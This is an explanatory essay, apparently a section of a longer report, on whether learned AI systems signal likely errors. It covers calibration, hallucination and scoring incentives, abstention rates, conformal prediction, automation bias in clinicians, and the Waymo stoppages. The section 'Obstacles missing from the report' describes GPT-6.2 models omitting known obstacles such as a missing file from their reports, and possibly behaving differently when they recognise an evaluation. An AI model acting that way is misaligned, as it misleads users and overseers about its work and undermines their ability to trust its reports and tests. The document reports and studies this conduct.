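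Climate simulation tests the models further, because it often involves conditions that have never occurred. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, gave several learned models the sea-surface temperatures of 1979 to 2024 and had them simulate the atmosphere. The models matched a conventional physics-based model on the past climate, although some underestimated the warming trend. In tests outside the historical range, their predictions diverged from one another. One such test, described in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), changed the temperature of the whole sea surface by the same amount. Like the image generators trained to draw arrows, the models agreed only where data had constrained them.

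### Which conditions favoured which kind

The programmed systems did best when the new case, such as a shorter gap or a hotter day, only changed the value of a quantity already in their equations. They did worst when the case required an action or a concept that nobody had included, such as driving around a wreck. MYCIN's advice on cholera also failed because the program lacked a concept it needed. The 1980s premise that programs fail outside foreseen cases fits this second kind of case much better than the first.

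Learned systems did best when their training included a case that worked the same way as the new one, even if it came from another ocean or another field of text. When a whole kind of case was missing, they tended to produce output that would have been normal in training. The breadth of the training data therefore often mattered more than whether the system was learned. A translation system trained on all five fields handled the subtitle that most of the more narrowly trained systems got wrong.

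Designs that combine learned and hand-written parts have the best record on the rare driving scenes. They benefited most clearly when the hand-written part had a narrow, precisely definable job, such as rejecting a path that leads to a collision. This approach helps less when both parts misjudge a case, and it would be hard to apply to translation, where nobody can write a short formula for whether a sentence means the same as the original.

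Some of the main results depended on the scoring as much as on the systems. PDM-Closed gained points it could earn without changing lanes. Learned weather models lost on record heat when researchers compared single-number forecasts and won when they compared probabilities, though the two tests also used different models and years. Neither "rules generalize" nor "learned models cannot extrapolate" holds in general.

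The way the systems failed was somewhat more consistent. The programmed or table-based systems more often left the job visibly unfinished, such as by leaving a German word in the sentence or a car waiting behind a wreck, while the learned ones more often finished it incorrectly. The physics-based ensemble is a large exception. For about two in five heat records, all 50 of its forecasts were too cool, and their close agreement would have made the forecast look more certain than it was.

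## Do learned systems signal when they are likely to be wrong?

When the translation system trained on the Koran turned "Look around you" into "Take heed of your own souls", nothing in the output indicated that the translation might be wrong. Writers on AI safety have generalized from cases like this to the claim that learned systems fail silently, and over the years they have come to state it without qualifications.

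In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research topics for the field, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues describe speech recognizers that learned from clean recordings. These do very poorly on noisy speech, yet are often highly confident in their wrong answers. The evidence was informal and came from what some of the paper's authors had seen while training such systems. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton wrote in *Failing Loudly* (2018) that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently", though one might hope that well-designed software would warn about unexpected inputs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the safety of AI agents, states without qualification that distribution shifts "create silent failures".

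This contrast gives other software too much credit. MYCIN printed its inadequate advice on cholera in the same format as its good advice, and Rabanser and colleagues wrote only that one might hope for warnings from other software. The claim about learned systems is easier to test, because most of them calculate a probability for each answer. If that probability is usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones, the system gives a signal, whether or not the user sees it.

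### What a confidence figure can reveal

Researchers usually measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a system's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

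Here n is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in group b.

Suppose a network labels 100 photographs. It is 95 percent confident about 60 of them and gets 54 (90 percent) right. It is 70 percent confident about the other 40 and gets 24 (60 percent) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the photographs, so it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. A perfectly calibrated system would score 0.

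But a network can have an ECE of 0 without helping users find its errors. This network got 78 photographs right. If it had given every photograph a confidence of 78 percent, its ECE would have been 0, but users couldn't have told which 22 labels were wrong. The overconfident network is more useful because rechecking only its 40 less confident answers will find 16 of the 22 errors. Confidence figures work as a warning when they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. They must also be calibrated if the user wants to read them as frequencies.

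Chuan Guo, Geoff Pleiss and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that the deep networks of the 2010s were more accurate than a small network from the 1990s but much too confident. One image classifier with 110 layers had an ECE of about 16.5 points on a dataset with 100 categories. Dividing all its scores by a single constant, chosen using examples held back from training, reduced the ECE to about 1.3 points. This didn't change the order of the scores, so the network's answers stayed the same. The overconfidence on familiar cases was therefore severe but easy to correct.

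Correcting a network's confidence with a single constant worked less well on unfamiliar photographs. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia, Emily Fertig and colleagues tested several methods on photographs with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other damage. Calibration got worse as the damage increased, whichever method they used. The single constant did well on clean photographs but fell behind other methods on damaged ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best as damage increased, and about five networks were enough to get most of the benefit.

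A constant fitted to clean photographs would fail on foggy ones. If fog leaves the example network's confidence unchanged, but the network now gets only 36 of the first 60 photographs right and 12 of the other 40, its ECE rises from 7 to 37 points. No one could have worked out from the clean photographs how large a correction the foggy ones would need. The ranking survives in this example because the network is still right more often on the first group (60 percent) than on the second (30 percent), but a real shift can damage the ranking too.

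Matthias Minderer, Josip Djolonga and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that some of the most accurate recent image classifiers, particularly vision transformers, were also among the best calibrated, and that their calibration suffered less under distribution shift. The kind of network strongly affected calibration, and neither its size nor the amount of training fully explained the difference. The overconfidence that Guo's team measured in an earlier generation of networks is therefore not a constant feature of machine learning.

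### The Air Force's missile detector

In a well-known military example, an experimental US Air Force program for recognizing targets remained confident when it failed. The program performed well on data from one sensor, which viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then switched to another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said in a talk that the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", as Defense One reported in 2021 in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

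Simpson's remarks leave out how many images the test used and how the Air Force measured confidence. If 90 percent was the average confidence over the new images, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 65 points, about four times the worst figure quoted above from Guo's team. Withholding every answer with a confidence of 50 percent or less would not have helped much. For the average to reach 90 percent, at most 20 images in 100 can have had confidence that low, even if all the others had 100 percent. About 75 answers in 100 were wrong, so the rule would have missed at least 55 of those errors.

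Simpson found the false confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and blamed both on people having "fed it the wrong training data." That explains the 25 percent accuracy well. It explains the 90 percent confidence less completely, because a program trained on the wrong data could in principle have been unsure about every overhead view. Training lowers a network's confidence where confidence leads to mistakes on the training examples, and those examples included no overhead views on which to make such mistakes.

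The obvious fix is more varied data, but this is harder to get for missiles than for driverless cars. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator whom the article also cites, attributes this kind of brittleness to training on too many images from one vantage point. Armed forces may have a huge number of satellite and drone images of missiles but very few from other vantage points, and they cannot photograph another country's launchers at will. Some now generate artificial images from real ones, which will help only if the generated overhead views look like real ones.

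### Why language models guess

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can signal doubt by answering "I don't know", but for several years successive models became less likely to do so. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), by Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues, compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on questions of graded difficulty, including sums and anagrams, and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The larger and more heavily trained models gave more correct answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers to many that earlier models had avoided. As questions got harder, avoidance rarely increased as fast as errors did. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

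Some of the early models' avoidance consisted of off-topic replies, which are visible failures but hardly judgements about the limits of the models' knowledge. The study covers models from 2023 and earlier, so its rates are now historical. But it established that a system can become more accurate while giving less warning when it is wrong.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a two-part explanation, with one part for each of two stages of training. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

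In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare generating a true statement with the apparently easier task of classifying a given statement as valid or invalid. They prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the error rate of a classifier built from the same model, apart from correction terms that are usually small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has no basis for classifying a birthday it hasn't learned. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, the model should be wrong about at least 20 percent of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

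The theorem allows for a model that never says anything false, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything, but that model would imitate its training text very poorly. The theorem also doesn't imply false confidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to produce good calibration, because a model with systematically wrong probabilities could improve its imitation by adjusting them. They cite OpenAI's published measurements of GPT-4 on a set of multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model's ECE was below 1 point. It rose above 7 after the later stage of training, which is meant to make the model a helpful assistant.

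Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10 percent sure of a date earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know", so it scores best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined scored answers this way. The tenth might give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a fabrication. Developers who choose between models by their scores will therefore tend to select one that guesses when it is unsure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to training on human ratings, which can reward a confident reply whether or not it is correct.

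The remedy they propose is to print a confidence target t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 75 percent, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 60 percent sure would then expect to lose 0.6 points by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), and one that is 80 percent sure would expect to gain 0.2.

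The second part of Kalai and colleagues' argument is weaker because developers don't have to follow the incentive it describes. They can reward abstention in training regardless of what public leaderboards count. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded models for answering "I don't know" and varied the size of the reward. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in the larger models. This supports Kalai and colleagues' claim that scoring affects whether models guess, but it weakens any suggestion that models must keep guessing until the whole field changes its tests.

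OpenAI's public summary of the Kalai paper shows how accuracy scores can hide differences in how often models are wrong. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24 percent right and GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers puts o4-mini, the older model, slightly ahead. But o4-mini was wrong on 75 percent of questions and abstained on 1 percent, while GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26 percent and abstained on 52 percent.

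The three different birthdays that DeepSeek gave are also a signal of error. Each date looks reliable on its own, but the disagreement among them makes it obvious that they are guesses. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that use such inconsistencies to detect hallucinations. These methods miss errors that a model repeats in every run, and most of Claude Opus 5.5's errors on the satellite-image questions were of this kind.

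### Error and abstention rates now

Current models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer and gets zero for abstaining, and its net score is reported on a scale from −100 to 100. This scoring rule corresponds to a confidence target of 50 percent, in Kalai and colleagues' terms.

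When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, the leading models scored slightly above 0, so they were wrong nearly as often as they were right. By late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score, 54. The organization had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is probably larger than it looks.

A model can achieve a low published hallucination rate by declining many questions. Artificial Analysis defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4 percent, but it got at most about half of the questions right, because its net score is not among the three highest, the lowest of which is 46.

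One can work out the full breakdown for two of the models from their published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or answered in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the test, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two thirds of the time, compared with 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Of the questions each model answered in full, about 24 percent of Claude's answers and about 7 percent of Gemini's were wrong. Both are learned systems near the top of the field, so a difference this large must come from how their developers trained and configured them.

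These are hard but ordinary factual questions. A model that has learned to decline obscure questions in law or medicine was presumably trained on many of them, so the test shows little about whether it would also decline when a case is unfamiliar in a way its developers had not considered.

### Obstacles missing from the report

A language model working as an agent can also fail silently by not mentioning a problem it ran into. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) announced two models that did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. In two of the tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this on a page titled "Blocker Deception".

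According to the card's summary, reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the models were more likely to omit "known obstacles". Here the model already had the information that the file was missing but didn't tell the user, so the problem is not poor calibration.

A conventional program that tries to open a missing file will usually stop and print an error message, unless a programmer has written code to handle the problem. An agent is less brittle, since it can look for a copy, rebuild the contents from other documents or finish the parts of the job that don't need the file. Most users would prefer that to a halt, but when the agent carries on there is no visible failure, and they learn that the file was missing only if the agent reports it.

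OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. If instructions alone can do that, the models could already report obstacles, and training had left them in the habit of not doing so. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing evaluations, and Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading as this recognition increases. If a model reports obstacles more faithfully when it recognizes a test, omissions could be more common in ordinary work than in tests.

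### Withholding doubtful answers

The simplest way to use a confidence figure is to set a threshold. The system gives the answers that score above it and passes the rest to a person. Suppose that 100 of a system's 1,000 answers are wrong, and that 200 answers fall below the threshold, including 80 of the errors. The other 800 answers contain 20 errors, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. But a person has to deal with 120 answers that were right.

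Then conditions change, and 300 of the next 1,000 answers are wrong. The same threshold now withholds 150 answers and catches 90 errors.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Answers withheld | 200 | 150 |
| Errors among the withheld answers | 80 | 90 |
| Errors among the answers given | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 210 of 850 (24.7%) |

The confidence figure still carries some information, since withholding 150 answers at random would have caught only about 45 errors, half as many as the threshold did. But the threshold now catches 30 percent of the errors instead of 80 percent. The user's error rate rises almost tenfold, from 2.5 to nearly 25 percent, whereas without the threshold it would have tripled, from 10 to 30 percent. The user is still better off with the threshold, but someone who had come to rely on the 2.5 percent rate will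 get far more wrong answers than they expect.

The number of withheld answers is also misleading. It has fallen from 200 to 150, so a manager who watched only that number might conclude that the cases had become easier.

Spot checks would expose the problem quickly. A person who checks 50 of the system's answers should find about one error before the shift and about 12 after it. This requires somebody who can establish the right answers soon enough to matter. A hospital can ask a second radiologist, and anyone can check a forecast of tomorrow's temperature a day later.

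### Noticing that the inputs have changed

Engineers can also look for signs of a shift in the inputs without knowing the right answers. Rabanser and colleagues compared methods for detecting shifts on several datasets, changing the images or the mix of categories by different amounts. The most successful method runs both familiar and new images through an already trained classifier, which reduces each image to a short list of numbers, and then applies a statistical test of whether the two sets of lists could have come from the same source.

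In the threshold example, such a test would raise an alarm at the fall in withheld answers that falsely reassured the manager, because it looks for a change in either direction. If the system normally withholds 20 percent of its answers, chance alone would typically move the count in a batch of 1,000 by about 13 either way. A fall of 50 is nearly four times that.

This kind of alarm applies to a batch of inputs and does not identify which answers are wrong. It can also go off when nothing is wrong. If a detector that usually reports tanks in 10 images out of 100 reports 25, the detector may be failing in new conditions, or there may be more tanks. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also trained a model to distinguish the new inputs from the old ones. They examined the inputs it distinguished most easily to see what had changed, which helped them judge whether a shift was harmful. But this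 still requires enough inputs to accumulate, so it can't help a warning system facing its first real attack.

Judging a single input is harder. Pomerleau's method of having ALVINN redraw each road was an early attempt, and it worked because his network was so small. A natural modern version is to train a network to estimate how probable an image is, then reject improbable ones. Eric Nalisnick, Akihiro Matsukawa and colleagues tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019) and found that it can fail. Networks trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had trained on, even though a person would easily see that the house numbers were unfamiliar. This is probably because pictures of house numbers are smoother and vary less, so a network that has learned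 how neighbouring pixels are related in photographs can predict them easily.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, gives a set of possible answers instead of one and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose a classifier has learned to name animals in photographs, and its builders want it to list a set of possible names that includes the right one at least 90 percent of the time. They take 99 labelled photographs that were not used in training. For each photograph, they calculate a score equal to 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct name, so a high score means that the classifier did badly. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and note the 90th. If it is 0.85, the program will list every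 name whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15 percent. For a new photograph with probabilities of 55 percent for lynx, 30 percent for cat and 10 percent for dog, it prints "lynx or cat".

The proof depends on where the new photograph would rank among all 100 if they were ordered from lowest to highest by the score of the correct name. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (leaving ties aside). It therefore has a 90 percent chance of having a rank of 90 or less. In that case its score is no higher than the 90th of the old scores, so the correct name is on the list. This holds however the classifier works and however good it is, but a worse classifier produces longer lists, which are a visible sign of doubt.

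The guarantee holds on average over all cases. If 10 percent of the photographs show snow, the sets could contain the right name for 95 percent of the clear photographs and only 45 percent of the snowy ones, and still average 90 percent overall. Builders can guard against this by calibrating separately for snow, if they have anticipated it and have enough labelled photographs of it.

More fundamentally, the proof assumes that a new case is as likely as any old one to have each rank, and a distribution shift breaks that assumption. If the builders of the Air Force's program had calibrated it on oblique views, and it was then 90 percent confident in a wrong answer, it could have printed a set containing only that answer, with a stated coverage of 90 percent that no longer applied. And if the right answer isn't among the possible names, no set can contain it.

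Later methods relax the assumption but require other information. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed that the guarantee can be restored when the mixture of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. Their method gives more weight to old cases of the kinds that have become more common. This requires knowing how much more common each kind has become, and it fails for a kind that never occurred before. The method in Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès's *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) enlarges the sets after each miss and shrinks them after each success, so that coverage over a long period approaches the target however the inputs change. It must be given the right answer after each prediction, and it can miss while it adjusts. This is a new form of Thompson's condition,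 since the method suits weather forecasting, where mistakes come to light and more forecasts follow, but does not help with a decision to launch missiles.

### How much of the silence comes from learning

On cases like those in training, very little of a learned system's failure to signal likely errors comes from learning itself. Guo's team removed most of one network's overconfidence by choosing a single number. GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining, but later training damaged its calibration. Two models of similar accuracy can differ severalfold in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. These differences came from people's decisions about what to reward and whether to allow "I don't know" as an answer. People also choose to make a classifier divide 100 percent among a fixed list of names, which leaves it no way to indicate that the right answer isn't on the list.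 The rule-based system MYCIN had the same gap, with a fixed list of 120 organisms.

A learned system's confidence can be unreliable on unfamiliar cases, because the confidence is itself learned. Training adjusts it where there are examples to check it against. Elsewhere it is a by-product of the fit, and Hein and colleagues proved that for one common type of network it can even rise with distance from the data. This part of the "silent failure" claim does seem to follow from learning by example. But wrong answers on unfamiliar cases don't always come with high confidence. The networks that Kang and colleagues tested often, though not dependably, drifted towards an uncertain guess.

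A designer can add a rule that makes the system less certain as inputs get further from the training data. But the designer has to decide what "further" means, and the pictures of house numbers show how badly a plausible choice can turn out. The builders of MYCIN were in much the same position, since their program could report an unrecognized response only because they had given it a list to check against. For the Air Force's missile detector, someone would have had to collect overhead views or decide in advance how unusual a picture must be before the program withholds an answer. A strict enough limit would have stopped most of the wrong answers on overhead views, but it would probably also have withheld some correct answers on pictures taken from slightly unusual angles.

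## When is a silent error worse than a visible failure?

A system that abstains more often makes fewer silent errors but leaves more cases for people to handle. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of failure is. The same comparison determines whether a learned system is an improvement on a rule-based one if it fails less often but its failures are harder to notice.

A simple model adds up the two costs:

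expected loss = flagged failures × cost of handling one + silent errors × cost of the harm from one

Suppose that someone handles each visible, or flagged, failure at a loss of 1 unit, perhaps ten minutes of a specialist's time, and that each silent error causes a loss of 50 units. In 1,000 cases, a rule-based system fails 100 times, 10 of them silently, so its total loss is 90 × 1 + 10 × 50 = 590. A learned system fails only 30 times, but 27 of those failures are silent, so its total loss is 3 × 1 + 27 × 50 = 1,353, more than twice as large.

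These numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the ranking. If s of the learned system's 30 failures are silent, its loss is 30 + 49s, which is below the other system's 590 only if s is 11 or lower. The ranking also depends on how harmful silent errors are. If a silent error is h times as harmful as a flagged failure, the learned system loses 3 + 27h and the other system loses 90 + 10h, so the learned system is better when h is less than about 5. That may well be true of film subtitles, but it is unlikely to be true of cancer diagnoses.

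### When nobody has time to take over

The model applies only if somebody is available to handle a flagged failure. If there isn't enough time to handle it, a "no match" message does as much harm as a wrong answer. Every failure then counts as 50 in harm, so the total is 5,000 for the rule-based system and 1,500 for the learned system.

Missile defence is a job of this kind, so by this reasoning the Pentagon should have preferred whichever program failed less often. But nobody could have known which one that was without the realistic tests that Parnas thought impossible.

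In some jobs, doing nothing is safe. Suppose the same two systems read radar signals and can launch missiles in retaliation, and that all 1,000 signals are harmless. A "no match" withholds the launch and does very little harm, even if nobody is on duty. A silent error falsely reports an attack and launches the missiles. If withholding counts as a loss of 1 and a mistaken launch as a loss of 50, the total losses are again 590 and 1,353. The harm from a mistaken nuclear launch would be vastly greater than 50, which makes the learned system's 17 additional silent errors even more important.

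Withholding is safe in this example only because none of the signals is a real attack. Supporters of launch on warning worried about a real attack, which would destroy missiles left in their silos. How safe it is to withhold therefore depends on how rare real attacks are, as well as on the software.

| Situation | Cost of a flagged failure | Cost of a silent error | Rule-based system loses | Learned system loses |
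|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person can take over | 1 | 50 | 590 | 1,353 |
| Nobody has time to take over | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Nobody has time, but doing nothing is safe | 1 | 50 | 590 | 1,353 |

Many real jobs fall between the first two rows, because a person can take over but only late or at some expense. The systems are equally harmful overall when a flagged failure does about 10 units of harm, a fifth as much as a silent error.

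### How often people catch a wrong answer

So far we have assumed that people deal properly with every flagged failure and never notice a silent error. If users catch some silent errors at a cost of 1 each, the learned system's disadvantage shrinks. But with these numbers, they would have to catch about 92 percent for the two systems to break even.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, makes such a high rate hard to reach. Researchers first described it in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributes the bias to limited attention. People given automated advice tend to skip their own check, especially when they have a lot else to think about.

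*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale based partly on how suspicious an image looks, and saw a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

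These figures overstate the harm from wrong advice, because the baseline is correct advice rather than no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying them directly to practice, since the AI system was simulated. The simulated system gave wrong suggestions for 30 percent of the 40 mammograms, an error rate few hospitals would tolerate.

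*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares wrong advice with no advice. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. With so few readers, this is only modest evidence that expertise can protect against automation bias, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were still affected by it.

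Training people to question AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. After statistical adjustment, that group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group.

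The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, scores on those fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong suggestion was probably larger.

### Errors that look well supported

An experiment with dermatologists comes closest to comparing noticeable errors with unnoticeable ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers medical questions and cites its sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer.

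CORA raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, the physician started out right and CORA was wrong. In 25 of these, none of the sources seemed to support CORA's answer, and physicians kept their own in 23 (92 percent). In the other 23, at least one source seemed to support CORA's answer, and physicians kept their own in only 8 (35 percent).

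The break-even rate in the invented example also happens to be 92 percent. At a catch rate of 35 percent, the rule-based system would lose about 420 and the learned one about 890. So whether fewer but less visible failures are an improvement could depend on something as superficial as whether a wrong answer comes with a plausible citation.

The figures come from a small number of decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting sources at random, so physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer may have been readier to see support for it. Removing citations would not be a good remedy in any case, because physicians who started out wrong adopted a correct answer 77 percent of the time when it seemed supported and 34 percent when it did not.

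People can also do well without much warning if the machine is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Only 12 of those 120, or 0.2 percent of all readings, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Improvements in accuracy were more common than losses. This counts somewhat against Parnas's worry that a program that almost always works is more dangerous than a bad one, at least for experts who can examine the same slide themselves.

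In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 percent. The AI's advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements but abandon 38 right ones. Under time pressure, they did not follow wrong advice more often, but their estimates were further off when they did follow it.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its answer before forming their own. The physicians using CORA had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, so their results may be better than those of a busy doctor who reads the AI's answer first.

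### The cars that stopped in San Francisco

Visible failures can do serious harm too. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars, which rely heavily on learned software, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they may also pause and request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, which is a form of abstention.

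Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, and that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog and left some cars waiting in already crowded streets. The Voice of San Francisco, covering a city hearing in March 2026, reported 1,593 stoppages. Just over 800 cars entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, each stoppage lasted at least two minutes.

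Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. Suppose each can settle one request a minute. If 60 requests arrive every minute, hardly any car waits. If 80 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request waits more than eight minutes for an assistant. The cost of handling a flagged failure therefore varies, although the simple model treats it as fixed. It can be small on an ordinary day and rise steeply when one cause makes many cars ask for help at once. The Eastport panel's satellite groups were also vulnerable to a shared cause.

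The stopped cars also caused problems for people who had nothing to do with them. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. A city supervisor contrasted waits of that length with the legal limit of 30 seconds.

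Stopping to request a human check was a cautious choice for one car at a dark intersection. But stopping is a safe default only if the car is out of the way and few others are doing the same, and neither was true on December 20. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". If this works, fewer cars will block the streets, but people will check fewer of the cars' decisions, and any mistakes in the unchecked decisions will be silent.

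Stopped cars became a problem again. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for new state standards after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations.

In November 2026 the cars failed in the opposite way, by driving on when they should have stopped. Three entered part of a freeway that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, but California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing repeated incursions into places where people were working. The state was less tolerant of a few cars that kept going than of hundreds that stopped, which fits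 a model in which wrongly driving on is far worse than wrongly stopping.

### Alarms that people stop hearing

People can also overlook a flagged failure when there are too many other flags. Intensive care monitors, for example, sound an alarm whenever a reading crosses a limit. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds. More than 80 percent require no action. Staff become desensitized and respond late or not at all, which researchers call alarm fatigue.

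*Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* reports that responding to alarms takes up 35 percent of an intensive-care nurse's working time, even though only 5 to 13 percent of alarms lead to treatment or another intervention. The US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related deaths, according to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*. That number presumably includes deaths from faulty or badly set alarms as well as ignored ones, so it does not measure alarm fatigue alone.

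The same thing could happen to a learned system that abstains when in doubt. Suppose the learned system in the example starts passing its 100 least confident answers to a person, and these include 20 of its 27 silent errors. With the 3 failures it already flagged, the person now has 103 cases to handle, and 7 errors remain silent. The loss falls from 1,353 to 103 + 7 × 50 = 453, which is lower than the rule-based system's 590.

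But the answer was already right in 80 of the 103 cases, or 78 percent, which is close to the share of intensive-care alarms that need no action. If the person tires of confirming right answers and approves 10 of the 20 wrong ones without checking, the loss rises to 93 + 17 × 50 = 943, and the rule-based system again has the lower loss.

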